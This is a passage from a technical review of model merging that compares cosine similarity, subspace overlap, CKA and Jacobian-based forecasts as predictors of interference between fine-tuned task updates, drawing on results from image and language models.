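| TSV-Merge | 0.627 | 0.692 | 0.082 | −0.068 | −0.079 |
| TIES | 0.463 | 0.543 | −0.001 | 0.064 | 0.281 |
| DARE | 0.596 | 0.684 | 0.039 | −0.047 | −0.007 |

The combined predictions are useful for ranking partners for a new task, although they leave at least half of the variance unexplained, while cosine is close to useless. With 190 independent pairs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.14 to be significant at the 5% level, and cosine's highest is 0.082. This is much stronger evidence against cosine than Cao and colleagues' 28 pairs provide.

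On its own, the overlap of the strongest input directions is no better than cosine similarity at predicting how well a merge works, and the sign of its correlation depends on the merging method. For TIES, the best single predictor is the overlap of the ten weakest directions, which the updates hardly change. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the strongest directions determine how well a merge works.

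Zhou and colleagues also removed each group of measures in turn and refitted the weights. The table shows how the average correlation on held-out pairs changed.

| Group removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | −0.149 | −0.131 |
| Singular vectors and values | −0.045 | −0.014 |
| Hidden states | +0.002 | −0.059 |
| Whole updates, including cosine | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Closeness to a single direction | +0.020 | +0.012 |

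Subspaces add a little information, then, and for TIES on ViT-B/16 they add a lot (removing them costs 0.170). The gradients matter most. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a matter of gradient alignment, but the measure with by far the largest weight is the distance between the two models' gradients, which also depends on their lengths. If g_A and g_B are the gradients, then

‖g_A − g_B‖² = ‖g_A‖² + ‖g_B‖² − 2 g_A · g_B

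When the gradients are nearly orthogonal, this distance depends mostly on their size and little on their direction. The cosine between the gradients has a much smaller weight, and its correlation with the scores on its own never exceeds 0.09. Large gradients may mark tasks that the models had not learned well. If so, part of the predictions' success would come from knowing which tasks are fragile, not how two tasks relate.

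### Whether overlap harms or helps

Supporters of subspace comparison disagree about whether overlap helps or hurts merging. Gargiulo and colleagues treat it as interference and remove it. Zhou and colleagues give the overlap of the strongest input directions a positive weight for every merging method, and conclude that a good merge requires it. *No Task Left Behind* likewise finds that the tasks most aligned with others keep the most accuracy.

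Zhou and colleagues' positive weight on the overlap of the strongest input directions is weak evidence that pairs with more overlap merge better. Their predictor mostly uses the difference between that overlap and the overlap of the weakest directions. On ViT-B/16, the two weights are +0.014 and −0.015 for TSV-Merge, and +0.009 and −0.007 for weight averaging. In the table of single measures, pairs with more overlap merged very slightly worse for three of the methods.

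TSV-Merge and Iso-C also both reduce the weight of pieces that many tasks share, although the two methods sound opposed. Suppose that all T updates contain the same piece uvᵀ, with various strengths. Task arithmetic adds those strengths. TSV-Merge replaces U and V with the nearest matrices whose columns are orthonormal, which makes the strength along uvᵀ the average of the original strengths. It therefore keeps the shared piece but counts it once instead of T times. In Iso-C, pieces that many tasks share have the largest singular values in the sum, so they shrink the most when the method makes all the singular values equal.

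Both methods therefore limit the overshoot that comes from adding a shared component many times, and their results are close. On eight tasks with ViT-B/16, *No Task Left Behind* reports an accuracy of 75.4% for task arithmetic, 89.0% for TSV-Merge and 90.6% for Iso-C. (Both did worse than plain addition on Hitit and colleagues' public language models.)

Overlap can also help the tasks that share it while harming others in the same merge. Of Xia's eight tasks, the two digit tasks, MNIST and SVHN, have the most similar updates. When Xia raised the task arithmetic coefficient from 0.2 to 0.5, accuracy rose by 1.4 points on MNIST and 6.4 on SVHN, but fell by 40.0 points on SUN397, a scene task whose update overlaps much less with theirs. Whether overlap appears to help or harm may therefore depend on which tasks a study measures.

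Another experiment by Xia gives more direct evidence of harm. His merging method removes from each update the part in the strongest input directions of the other seven. In a sequential version, each update loses only the directions of the tasks before it in the list. SUN397 comes last, so its own update is the same in both versions, but in the sequential version the earlier updates can still act on its input directions. With eight directions per task, accuracy on SUN397 was 71.4% in the full version and 36.1% in the sequential one. The loss must come from the other updates, as expected from the argument about input directions, although those updates also still overlapped with each other.

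With 16 directions per task, the full version averaged 89.5% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for task arithmetic. Most of this gain does not require knowing which tasks overlap. When Xia instead removed the 16 strongest input directions of the summed update from every task, accuracy was still 86.5%.

The same method failed on language. Xia merged eight RoBERTa-large models fine-tuned on GLUE tasks. Their average overlap was 0.142, about nine times chance and slightly lower than for the image models. Adding the full updates gave an average score of 39.8, and removing the overlap first lowered it to 31.4. Task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.2 scored 59.7. A variant that separated out the part common to all tasks and applied the projection only to the rest reached 69.5. Similar amounts of overlap therefore had opposite effects in the image and language models, possibly because the language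 tasks all need the directions they share, though Xia did not test this.

Some of the disagreement may also come from measuring different things. Xia measures overlap in inputs, the Subspace Alignment Ratio measures overlap in outputs, and Singular Task Interference requires overlap in both. Averaging over layers could hide differences too. Gargiulo and colleagues found the most interference in the early layers of ViT-B/32, while Xia found no layer of ViT-B/16 that stood out. Neither tested whether overlap in particular layers predicts which pairs merge badly.

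### Adding an update in parts

Liu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *GLOBA*, tried to separate harmful overlap from helpful overlap. They used LLaMA-2-based language models that had been fine-tuned for math, code or following instructions. For each weight matrix, they built a common set of input and output directions from the singular vectors of the two updates being compared. They then expressed each update as a grid of numbers, with one row per output direction and one column per input direction. After discarding the weakest entries, they sorted the rest by whether the other update used the same row, the same column or the same entry.

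They then added one part of the code or instruction update at a time to the 7-billion-parameter math model. The scores are percentages on GSM8K for math and MBPP for code, and a win rate on AlpacaEval for instructions.

| Part added to the math model | Math, with code update | Code | Math, with instruction update | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | – | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| Neither inputs nor outputs shared | 51.5 | 18.8 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
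| Only outputs shared | 43.1 | 16.0 | 52.2 | 18.7 |
| Only inputs shared | 47.5 | 10.4 | 51.3 | 17.1 |
| Both shared, but different entries | 48.3 | 15.4 | 51.1 | 22.5 |
| Same entries, same sign | 5.4 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 16.6 |
| Same entries, opposite signs | 0.0 | 12.8 | 44.4 | 16.3 |
| All parts | 43.1 | 8.8 | 45.6 | 38.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that fully orthogonal parts never conflict, and that overlapping parts can either harm or help. They have good evidence for the second conclusion. Adding same-sign entries from the code update almost destroyed the math model's ability, but adding those from the instruction update slightly improved it, so even knowing the sign of an overlap is not enough to tell whether it is harmful.

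Their first conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. They prove that two updates with orthogonal inputs and outputs cannot cancel each other's contribution within one linear layer. Later layers can still combine the two contributions, as in the example of the unit that subtracts 4. The experiment does not rule this out, because the orthogonal part of the instruction update was harmless but did very little. It raised the win rate only from 13.0% to 13.4%, while the whole update raised it to 38.6%.

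The table also shows that the effect of one part of the code update depends on the other parts. The entries that the code update shares with the math update form two sets, split by sign. Adding only one of these sets reduces math accuracy to 5.4% or 0%, depending on the set, but adding the whole code update, which contains both, leaves it at 43.1%. Some of the damage must therefore come from separating parts that work together, so the scores for single parts do not measure how much each type of overlap contributes to a normal merge.

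A merged model can also outperform both specialists. Among the 13-billion-parameter models, the instruction model solved 31.2% of the MBPP problems, the code model 28.0%, and Liu and colleagues' merged model 36.8%. Combining the updates helped, but the interaction in the four-model sense was not necessarily positive. If the base model solved 20%, for example, the additive prediction would be 31.2 + 28.0 − 20 = 39.2%, and the interaction would be slightly negative.

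## Whether CKA and other kernel statistics do better

Measuring subspace overlap requires choosing how many directions to keep. Kernel statistics avoid that choice by comparing whole matrices. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which researchers developed to compare two networks' activations (the values their units output).

### HSIC and CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks that start from different random weights. Two such networks may learn the same features but assign them to different units, so comparing them unit by unit can miss the similarity. CKA instead uses both networks' activations on the same n inputs, and measures whether pairs of inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other.

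Put one layer's activations in a matrix X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's mean. Do the same for the other network to get Y. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then contain the inner product of every pair of inputs. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, multiplies K and L entry by entry and adds up the results:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KL) / (n − 1)² = ‖XᵀY‖² / (n − 1)²

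CKA removes the effect of size:

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

CKA is therefore the cosine between K and L, treated as two long lists of numbers, and is never negative. With one unit per network, it equals the squared correlation between the two units. If one unit outputs 1, 2 and 3 on three inputs and the other outputs 3, 2 and 1, their correlation is −1 but their CKA is 1. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that linear CKA treats positive and negative correlations alike in the one-unit case.

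This is the linear version. Other versions replace the inner product with a different kernel, usually the Gaussian (or RBF) kernel exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²). The bandwidth σ determines how close two inputs must be to count as similar. Alvarez proves that Gaussian CKA converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth grows, and Kornblith and colleagues found that the two gave similar results in most of their experiments.

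CKA is very good at identifying corresponding layers in different networks, the task it was built for. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image-recognition networks with the same design and different starting weights, then matched each layer to the most similar layer in each other network. Linear CKA found the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 22.2% for HSIC (CKA without the normalization), and 15.1% for the best of five methods based on canonical correlation.

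### Using rows of weights as samples

Applying CKA to updates means replacing X and Y with ΔW_A and ΔW_B, the two updates to the same weight matrix. Each row then corresponds to one of the layer's output units instead of an input, and contains the changes to that unit's incoming weights.

HSIC tests whether two variables are independent, using n independent observations of both. The rows of a weight update are not independent observations, so HSIC computed over them is not a valid test of independence. In plain gradient descent, each training example moves every row along the same vector, the layer's input. A matrix with 4,096 rows still comes from one training run, and treating the rows as 4,096 independent observations would make almost any shared tendency look significant. A valid test would need many independently trained updates.

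CKA can still describe how two updates are arranged, but it leaves out much of what matters. In terms of the singular value decomposition, and ignoring the subtraction of means, it equals

Σ σ_j² σ′_k² (u_j · u′_k)² / √(Σ σ_j⁴ × Σ σ′_k⁴)

The sum in the numerator runs over every pair of pieces. Unlike the ordinary inner product of two updates, CKA ignores the input directions v and removes the signs by squaring. If all the singular values are equal, CKA equals the subspace overlap of the output directions.

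Researchers can instead treat the columns as samples, in which case CKA compares the input directions and ignores the output directions. The table shows both versions for some simple updates, again without subtracting means. The vectors u₁ and u₂ are orthogonal, as are v₁ and v₂.

| Pair of updates | Cosine | CKA, rows as samples | CKA, columns as samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔW and ΔW | 1 | 1 | 1 |
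| ΔW and −ΔW | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u₁vᵀ and u₂vᵀ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second pair is the strongest evidence against CKA, which is 1 both for an update compared with itself and for an update compared with its reversal. Averaging an update with itself gives back the fine-tuned model and keeps its behavior, but averaging it with its reversal gives back the base model and removes whatever either update added.

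The updates uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ produce the same change in output but respond to different inputs. One might act only on medical questions and the other only on requests for code, in which case neither would affect the other's examples. With rows as samples, their CKA is nevertheless 1. Subtracting the column means doesn't help, because it changes both updates in the same way. (The score is undefined if all the entries of u are equal.)

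Both failures follow from properties that are useful for comparing activations. *POUR* (2025) proves that CKA(X, cX) = 1 when c rescales every feature and CKA(X, XR) = 1 when R is a rotation, and gives both results as reasons to trust CKA when training runs differ at random. Reversing an update is the case c = −1, and replacing v₁ with v₂ is a rotation. Comparing updates from a shared base doesn't require these invariances, because the units already match up.

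A Gaussian kernel has the same problem. It depends only on the distances between rows, and reversing or rotating an update doesn't change those distances.

CKA also gives little weight to the weaker parts of an update. A part with a tenth of the strongest part's singular value contributes a hundredth as much to K. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier finding that removing low-variance directions from activations barely changed CKA, even when it made the right answer much harder to read from them. Weak directions may matter for merging too, since Zhou and colleagues' best single predictor for TIES was the overlap of the ten weakest input directions.

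### The score to expect by chance

Two unrelated updates can have a high CKA just because of the shape of their matrices. Suppose X and Y are independent n × p matrices of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of K is the squared length of a row, which is about p. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two unrelated rows, so it has mean 0 and variance p.

When K and L are multiplied entry by entry, the off-diagonal products cancel on average, but the n diagonal products are each about p². The sum is therefore about np². The squared size of K is np² from the diagonal plus about n²p from the off-diagonal entries, and L has the same size. So

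CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (n + p)

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe give a version of this formula for matrices with different numbers of columns in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024). They tested it by comparing a random 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with others that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. According to the formula, the chance score rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range, even though the matrices are unrelated.

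For a rank-16 LoRA update BA, the number of columns that counts is 16, since A mostly just rotates the 16 columns of B into a larger space. This gives very different chance values for different types of updates:

| Random updates compared | Samples | CKA expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two full updates, 4,096 × 4,096 | Rows | 0.50 |
| A full update and a rank-16 update, 4,096 × 4,096 | Rows | 0.044 |
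| Two rank-16 updates, 4,096 × 4,096 | Rows | 0.004 |
| Two full updates, 16,384 × 4,096 | Rows | 0.20 |
| Two full updates, 16,384 × 4,096 | Columns | 0.80 |

A raw CKA of 0.3 would be below chance for two square full updates but more than 70 times the chance value for two LoRA updates. If a study mixed the two types, or averaged over matrices of different shapes, its CKA values would partly reflect the shapes of the updates.

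Real full updates are not random noise, so 0.5 is not the right baseline for them either. If two updates have fixed singular values but unrelated directions, the expected score is

√(D_A D_B) / n

where D_A and D_B are the participation ratios of their squared singular values, which roughly count the directions each update uses. With 4,096 rows, the expected score is 0.05 if both updates use about 200 directions and 0.005 if both use about 20. Unlike the cosine, whose average is zero for random directions, raw CKA therefore has a different baseline for each pair.

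The problem has affected work on activations. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) examines methods that use CKA to detect whether one language model derives from another. With 200 test inputs and 8,192 units, the CKA of unrelated activations was 0.976, the value the formula predicts. REEF, one of these methods, also uses 200 inputs.

### What debiasing repairs

The inflation comes from the diagonals of K and L, where each row is compared with itself. Debiased CKA sets those entries to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and replaces HSIC with an unbiased estimate:

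HSIC_u = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

Here 1 is a column of ones, and the last two terms replace the step of subtracting means. Debiased CKA can be negative, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a value near zero means no more agreement than chance. In Murphy and colleagues' simulation, debiased CKA detected no similarity between the random matrices, however many columns they had.

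Murphy and colleagues also compared image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same images. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Shuffling lowered raw CKA only slightly for fMRI recordings and did not change it for MEG recordings. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings. For the unshuffled recordings, it showed a small positive alignment with fMRI and none with MEG, so the apparent match with MEG had come entirely from the structure of the data.

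The same correction works for updates, even though their rows are not independent. The average of HSIC_u over all possible orderings of one update's rows is exactly zero, whatever the shape or rank of the matrices, so debiased scores for LoRA and full updates at least share a zero point. But random reordering is a suitable baseline only if an update is equally likely to affect any output unit. If fine-tuning this model usually changes certain units most, two unrelated updates will still have a positive score, so a study also needs a benign fine-tune as a control.

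Debiasing doesn't make the score sensitive to an update's sign or input directions. An update and its negative have the same K, and uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ have the same K up to scale, so each pair still has a debiased score of 1.

### Low scores for networks that behave alike

CKA can also fall sharply when a network's behavior hardly changes. Davari and colleagues proved this for what they call subset translation, in which some of the points (the rows of X) move a distance c in one direction while the rest stay where they are. As c grows, the CKA between the original points and the altered ones approaches

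(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D

where ρ is the share of points that stay in place (at most half), m is their mean, and D is the participation ratio of the data. The result also covers a single outlier. If only one point in 10,000 moves, the first factor is about 1/10,000, so moving one point far enough can bring CKA almost to zero.

They tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took the last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 images and moved some of them in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to about zero, although a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and altered activations with more than 90% accuracy.

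In another experiment, Davari and colleagues retrained the network to change the CKA between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers score as similar or all score as different, and accuracy fell from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also made the grid of scores form pictures of a carrot and a Christmas tree. Results with a Gaussian kernel were similar, though making all the layers score as different lowered accuracy to 84.3%.

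High scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and one not trained at all. The networks' early layers had fairly high CKA, but their filters were very different and not equally useful.

Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA, and that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. But such changes are easy to imagine in updates. Moving some rows of an update by cv adds the same vector to the incoming weights of several output units. If the layer's inputs never have a component along v, this addition does not affect behavior, but a large enough one would dominate K.

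Debiasing doesn't fix this. It removes the diagonal entries, which are each row's inner product with itself, but moving a group of rows together also changes the inner products between those rows, which lie off the diagonal. For a single outlier, debiasing removes the largest entry, but the outlier's products with the other rows remain and can still dominate the score.

Irrelevant noise has a similar effect. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, wanted to train networks to solve a task in new ways by penalizing similarity to a network that had already learned it. They decided against CKA because a network could lower the score by adding unrelated activity in other dimensions while keeping the old solution. If the shared solution occupies k dimensions and there are P samples, strong noise reduces CKA to at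 most about √(k/P).

For an update with 16 important directions and 4,096 rows, that limit is about 0.06, close to the 0.044 expected by chance between a full update and a rank-16 update. Two updates could therefore have the same effect on every input that matters and still look unrelated, if one also contained large random changes along unused input directions. Debiasing removes the noise on the diagonal, but strong noise also overwhelms the other entries.

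Researchers who compare activations can reduce some of these problems by adding inputs, but the number of rows in a weight matrix is fixed. This particularly limits CKA with narrow Gaussian kernels, which needs more data points. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), CKA with a narrow kernel varied slightly more between samples of 30,000 images than linear CKA did between samples of 10,000.

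Using another established measure may not settle the matter. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that CKA, canonical correlation and similar measures often disagree on basic questions, such as whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

### Activations that barely change

Researchers could apply CKA to the activations of two fine-tuned models, as its inventors intended. But models fine-tuned from the same base share most of their activations, so the scores tend to be close to 1. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained LoRA adapters of four ranks for Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instruction-answer examples. The table gives the range across the four ranks.

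| Layer | Base and adapted activations | Base activations and the change in them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.304–0.362 |
| 18 | 0.960–0.987 | 0.050–0.080 |
| 22 | 0.955–0.983 | 0.093–0.194 |
| 32 | 0.970–0.973 | 0.547–0.576 |
| 38 | 0.935–0.950 | 0.668–0.693 |

Because CKA is a cosine, these figures set a lower bound on the CKA between two adapted models. If each model has a CKA of c with the base, their CKA with each other is at least 2c² − 1, which is 0.75 when c is 0.935 and 0.996 when c is 0.999. In the early layers, CKA would therefore be nearly the same for every pair of adapters.

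On test prompts, the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model, so a CKA score near 1 may have been correct, and the study does not show that CKA misses important changes in behavior. Prasanth K also used one dataset and one random seed. But the second column shows the advantage of subtracting the base first, as with weights. The changes in activations varied widely in their similarity to the original activations, which the first column does not show.

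*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* applies linear CKA to fingerprints computed from weights to distinguish related models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and its Coder and Math versions, from unrelated ones. A high score between related models is useful for tracing ancestry, and it doesn't matter for that purpose that CKA ignores signs. But a developer can't predict whether Coder and Math will merge well just from knowing that they share a base.

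### CKA and merging

No published study appears to have tested whether CKA or HSIC between updates predicts measured interaction across many pairs. Zhou and colleagues' 28 measures include neither. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) comes closest, using CKA to explain why LoRA models are harder to merge than fully fine-tuned ones. It compares the outputs ΔW_A x and ΔW_B x that two updates produce from the same inputs, rather than the rows of the updates, so which input directions count depends on the data.

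For CLIP models fine-tuned on different image tasks, the average CKA was very high with full fine-tuning and much lower with LoRA. The paper infers that LoRA updates process inputs in misaligned ways, and proposes a method called KnOTS to align them. KnOTS places the updates side by side and applies a single singular value decomposition, so that each update becomes

ΔW_i = UΣV_iᵀ

with the same U and Σ for every task. It then merges the V_i matrices with an existing method and multiplies the result by UΣ. CKA between the outputs of the V_i matrices was much higher than between the original updates, and KnOTS improved merging by up to 4.3%.

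This is weak evidence that higher CKA makes merging easier, partly because random updates would produce the same contrast between full fine-tuning and LoRA. If two random updates have rank m and receive the same inputs, the CKA between their outputs is about

m / (m + D + 1)

where D is the participation ratio of the inputs. A full-rank random matrix roughly preserves the distances between inputs, so two such matrices give outputs with nearly the same arrangement. If the inputs vary mainly in 50 directions, two unrelated updates would have a CKA of about 0.94 at rank 768, the width of the smaller CLIP model, and 0.24 at rank 16. Debiasing would not remove this similarity, because the two sets of outputs really do share the arrangement of their inputs.

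The higher CKA after alignment is also hard to interpret. With task arithmetic, KnOTS adds the V_i matrices and multiplies by UΣ, which gives

UΣ(V_1 + V_2)ᵀ = ΔW_1 + ΔW_2

This is the same merged update as before, so in this case CKA rises even though the merged model is unchanged. Since multiplying by U doesn't affect CKA, the increase comes entirely from leaving out the scales in Σ. KnOTS can help only methods, such as TIES, that trim or compare individual numbers, because the new coordinates change those numbers.

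The paper also gives a small example to show why orthogonal updates may merge badly, and CKA fails on it too. A network multiplies its input by a first weight, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second weight. Both weights start at zero. One update is (1, 1), which makes the output positive for positive inputs, and the other is (−1, 1), which makes it positive for negative inputs. The updates are orthogonal, but no weighted sum makes the output positive for both kinds of input, and an equal sum always outputs zero. The updates conflict in the first weight, which turns an input x into x under one update and −x under the other. The CKA between those outputs is 1, which would suggest that the updates are perfectly aligned.

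HSIC without normalization might look like a better predictor than CKA because it depends on the lengths of the updates. Doubling both updates multiplies HSIC by 16, so a study would need to check that HSIC predicts interference better than those lengths alone.

Zhou and colleagues' 190 merged pairs would be a good place to test these statistics, because researchers can add new measures to the method. But there is little reason to expect much from CKA on the updates. With columns as samples, CKA is a weighted version of the overlap between input directions, and the overlap between the ten strongest input directions had almost no correlation with how well pairs merged.

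Zhou and colleagues had more success with a simpler comparison of activations. They averaged each model's final-layer activations over the same images and took the dot product of the two averages. Its correlation with merging success was as high as 0.572, while the cosine between updates stayed near zero. The dot product keeps the sign, size and identity of each unit, all of which CKA discards. But its success may be due to size. It also seems to overlap with their other measures, since removing all four activation measures made the combined prediction only a little worse.

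## The case for measuring the effect on the receiving model

Cosine similarity, subspace overlap and CKA all compare one update with another. The fourth view is that researchers should instead measure or estimate how an update changes the receiving model's outputs, because B's update can damage A's behavior only by changing the outputs of the model trained on A.

### Weight disentanglement

The ideal case is weight disentanglement, a concept that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues introduced in 2023. Updates are disentangled if each one changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x of a model with weights θ. For every input x from task A, and for any coefficients α_A and α_B in the range of interest,

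f(x; θ_base + α_A τ_A + α_B τ_B) = f(x; θ_base + α_A τ_A)

The same must hold with A and B exchanged, and the merged model must behave like the base model on inputs from neither task. The definition assumes that the tasks share no inputs.

Disentanglement rules out both interference and interaction. On an input from A, the model with both updates gives the same output as the model with only A's update, and the model with only B's update gives the same output as the base model. The four-way difference is therefore zero.

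The base model also affects whether updates are disentangled. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned networks with CLIP's design from random weights instead of trained ones. The smallest network averaged 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the eight updates together gave 5.5%, close to the 5.3% before any training. They conclude that disentanglement comes from a model's general training.

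It might seem that linearity would be enough. For a small update τ, the output of any smooth network is approximately

f(x; θ_base + τ) ≈ f(x; θ_base) + J(x)τ

where J(x), the Jacobian, contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. A linearized model uses the right-hand side in place of the network. The effects of updates on its outputs then add exactly, so the interaction is always zero.

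However, interference can remain even when the updates are orthogonal and do not interact. Suppose a linear model has two weights, both starting at zero, and outputs the inner product of the weights and the input. Task A has two inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with correct outputs 1 and −1, so fine-tuning gives τ_A = (1, −1). If τ_B = (1, 1), which is orthogonal to τ_A, the merged weights are (2, 0) and the outputs on A's inputs become 2 and 0, both wrong by 1.

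Linearization helps in practice. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned linearized versions of the smallest CLIP model, accuracy after adding eight updates was 76.5%, compared with 71.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. But ordinary fine-tuning does not stay in the linear range. Applying its updates to the linearized model gave an accuracy of only 57.1%.

### Penalizing the effect on other tasks

In a linearized model, adding B's update τ_B leaves A's outputs unchanged if J_A τ_B = 0, where J_A is the Jacobian of the outputs on A's inputs with respect to the weights. The product J_A τ_B is the first-order change in A's outputs when B's update is added. Software can calculate this Jacobian-vector product without building the whole Jacobian, which would have a column for every weight.

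Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Task Arithmetic*, turned this condition into a measure called τJp:

τJp = ½ (‖J_B τ_A‖² + ‖J_A τ_B‖²)

They took the derivatives at the base model and averaged the squared lengths over each task's inputs. They then trained linearized CLIP models on the usual eight image tasks and merged pairs of them. Pairs with a lower τJp kept more of their single-task accuracy, with correlations of −0.80, −0.84 and −0.61 for three model sizes. The plots include both ordinary linearized pairs and pairs trained to have a low τJp. If the correlations cover both groups, they may largely reflect the difference between the groups.

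The stronger evidence comes from lowering τJp on purpose. Yoshida and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training loss for any effect on the other tasks' outputs. The table gives average accuracy after adding all eight updates, either at full strength or scaled by the best single coefficient.

| Training | ViT-B/32, full strength | ViT-B/32, best coefficient | ViT-L/14, full strength | ViT-L/14, best coefficient |
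|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.9% | 70.4% | 37.6% | 84.0% |
| Linearized | 55.4% | 74.3% | 80.5% | 85.8% |
| Linearized, with penalty | 84.2% | 84.5% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

With the penalty, the eight updates work together at full strength almost as well as at the best coefficient. Weaker single-task learning does not explain the gain, since the figures imply that the penalty lowered the smaller model's single-task accuracy by only about a point. The penalty also raised the average of T5-small, a small language model, on four GLUE tasks from 73.0% to 82.7%. Linearized models have no interaction in their outputs, so the penalty removes interference.

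The linearized case also shows why cosine similarity can miss this effect. Under gradient descent, A's update is a weighted sum of the gradients for A's training examples. The inner product of τ_A and τ_B is therefore a weighted sum of B's effects on those examples, and the terms can cancel. In the two-weight example, B changes both outputs by 1, but the sum multiplies those changes by 1 and −1, so the inner product is zero. τJp squares each effect before averaging, so the effects cannot cancel.

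*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* starts from the same condition but reaches the opposite conclusion, that researchers should make updates orthogonal. Its derivation assumes that the gradient for a typical input from A points roughly along τ_A, which makes B's effect proportional to the cosine. Its orthogonality penalty raised the accuracy of merged linearized models by 0.9 to 1.7 points across three CLIP sizes. On the same tasks and sizes, with nearly identical starting accuracies, the τJp penalty raised accuracy by 5.0 to 10.2 points, but it had the advantage of using inputs from the other tasks.

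Later methods reduce the need for those inputs. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, write B's average squared effect on A's outputs as τ_Bᵀ G_A τ_B, where G_A is the average of JᵀJ over A's inputs. This has the same form as the curvature term in the case against cosine similarity. G_A is too large to store, so they approximate each layer's part of it with two smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 rows and columns, these contain about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. Someone still has to run A's data through the model once, but can then share the matrices instead of the data.

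In *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*, Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) calculate such matrices from a broad reference dataset, so the developer doesn't need to know the other tasks in advance. They also train an ordinary network to imitate a linearized one, because linearization roughly doubles the computation needed to run a model.

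### Forecasting the effect on ordinary models

All these methods change how the models are trained, so they can't help a developer who already has two ordinary fine-tuned models. *Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) tested whether a Jacobian-vector product can predict interference between such models. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 separately on six image tasks, and repeated this to get six independent sets of models. The six tasks give 30 ordered pairs, because one task's effect on another can differ from the reverse.

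For each pair, they ran 256 unlabeled images from A through the model fine-tuned on A. To predict how adding B's update, τ_B, would change the logits, they calculated the Jacobian-vector product for τ_B at that model and multiplied it by a strength α. They then added ατ_B to the model and compared the actual change in logits with the prediction. A's update stayed at full strength throughout.

At a strength of 0.4, the drop in A's accuracy correlated at 0.75 with the forecast drop and only 0.12 with the cosine between the updates. These figures come from one of the six sets. If the 30 pairs were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 0.53 to 0.87 for the forecast and −0.25 to 0.46 for cosine. The pairs share tasks, so both correlations are less certain than this, but the gap between them is large.

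Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show that B harms A more than A harms B. It also ignores the length of the updates and A's data. Another measure that uses A's data, part of an earlier gradient-based bound on merging error, reached 0.66. Much of the forecast's advantage may therefore come from using data at all, which would fit Zhou and colleagues' finding that gradient measures were their most useful group.

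The accuracy drops were also very small. At a strength of 0.4, A's accuracy changed by an average of 0.60 points, about one and a half images out of 256. The forecast's average error was 0.30 points. At full strength, the average change was 4.70 points and the forecast's average error was 2.38 points.

Hidekel and Raviv's method also forecasts whether the predicted class of a single image will change. At a strength of 0.4, it identified 75% of the images whose class changed, and 68% of the images it flagged did change. Flagging the same number of images by choosing those the model was least certain about would have been right 42% of the time.

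### Why the base model is the wrong place to look

τJp takes its derivatives at the base model, which is convenient because all the updates share it. Hidekel and Raviv compared this with taking them at the receiving model. At a strength of 0.2, averaged over all six sets, the cosine between the forecast and actual changes in logits was 0.95 at the receiving model and 0.12 at the base. (This 0.12 compares changes in outputs and has nothing to do with the correlation of 0.12 above.) Larger CLIP models gave similar results.

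The 0.95 is not surprising in itself, since a first-order forecast has to work for small enough changes. The failure at the base is more informative, because the difference between the two forecasts is an estimate of the interaction. The four-model formula can be rearranged as

interaction = [f(both) − f(A)] − [f(B) − f(base)]

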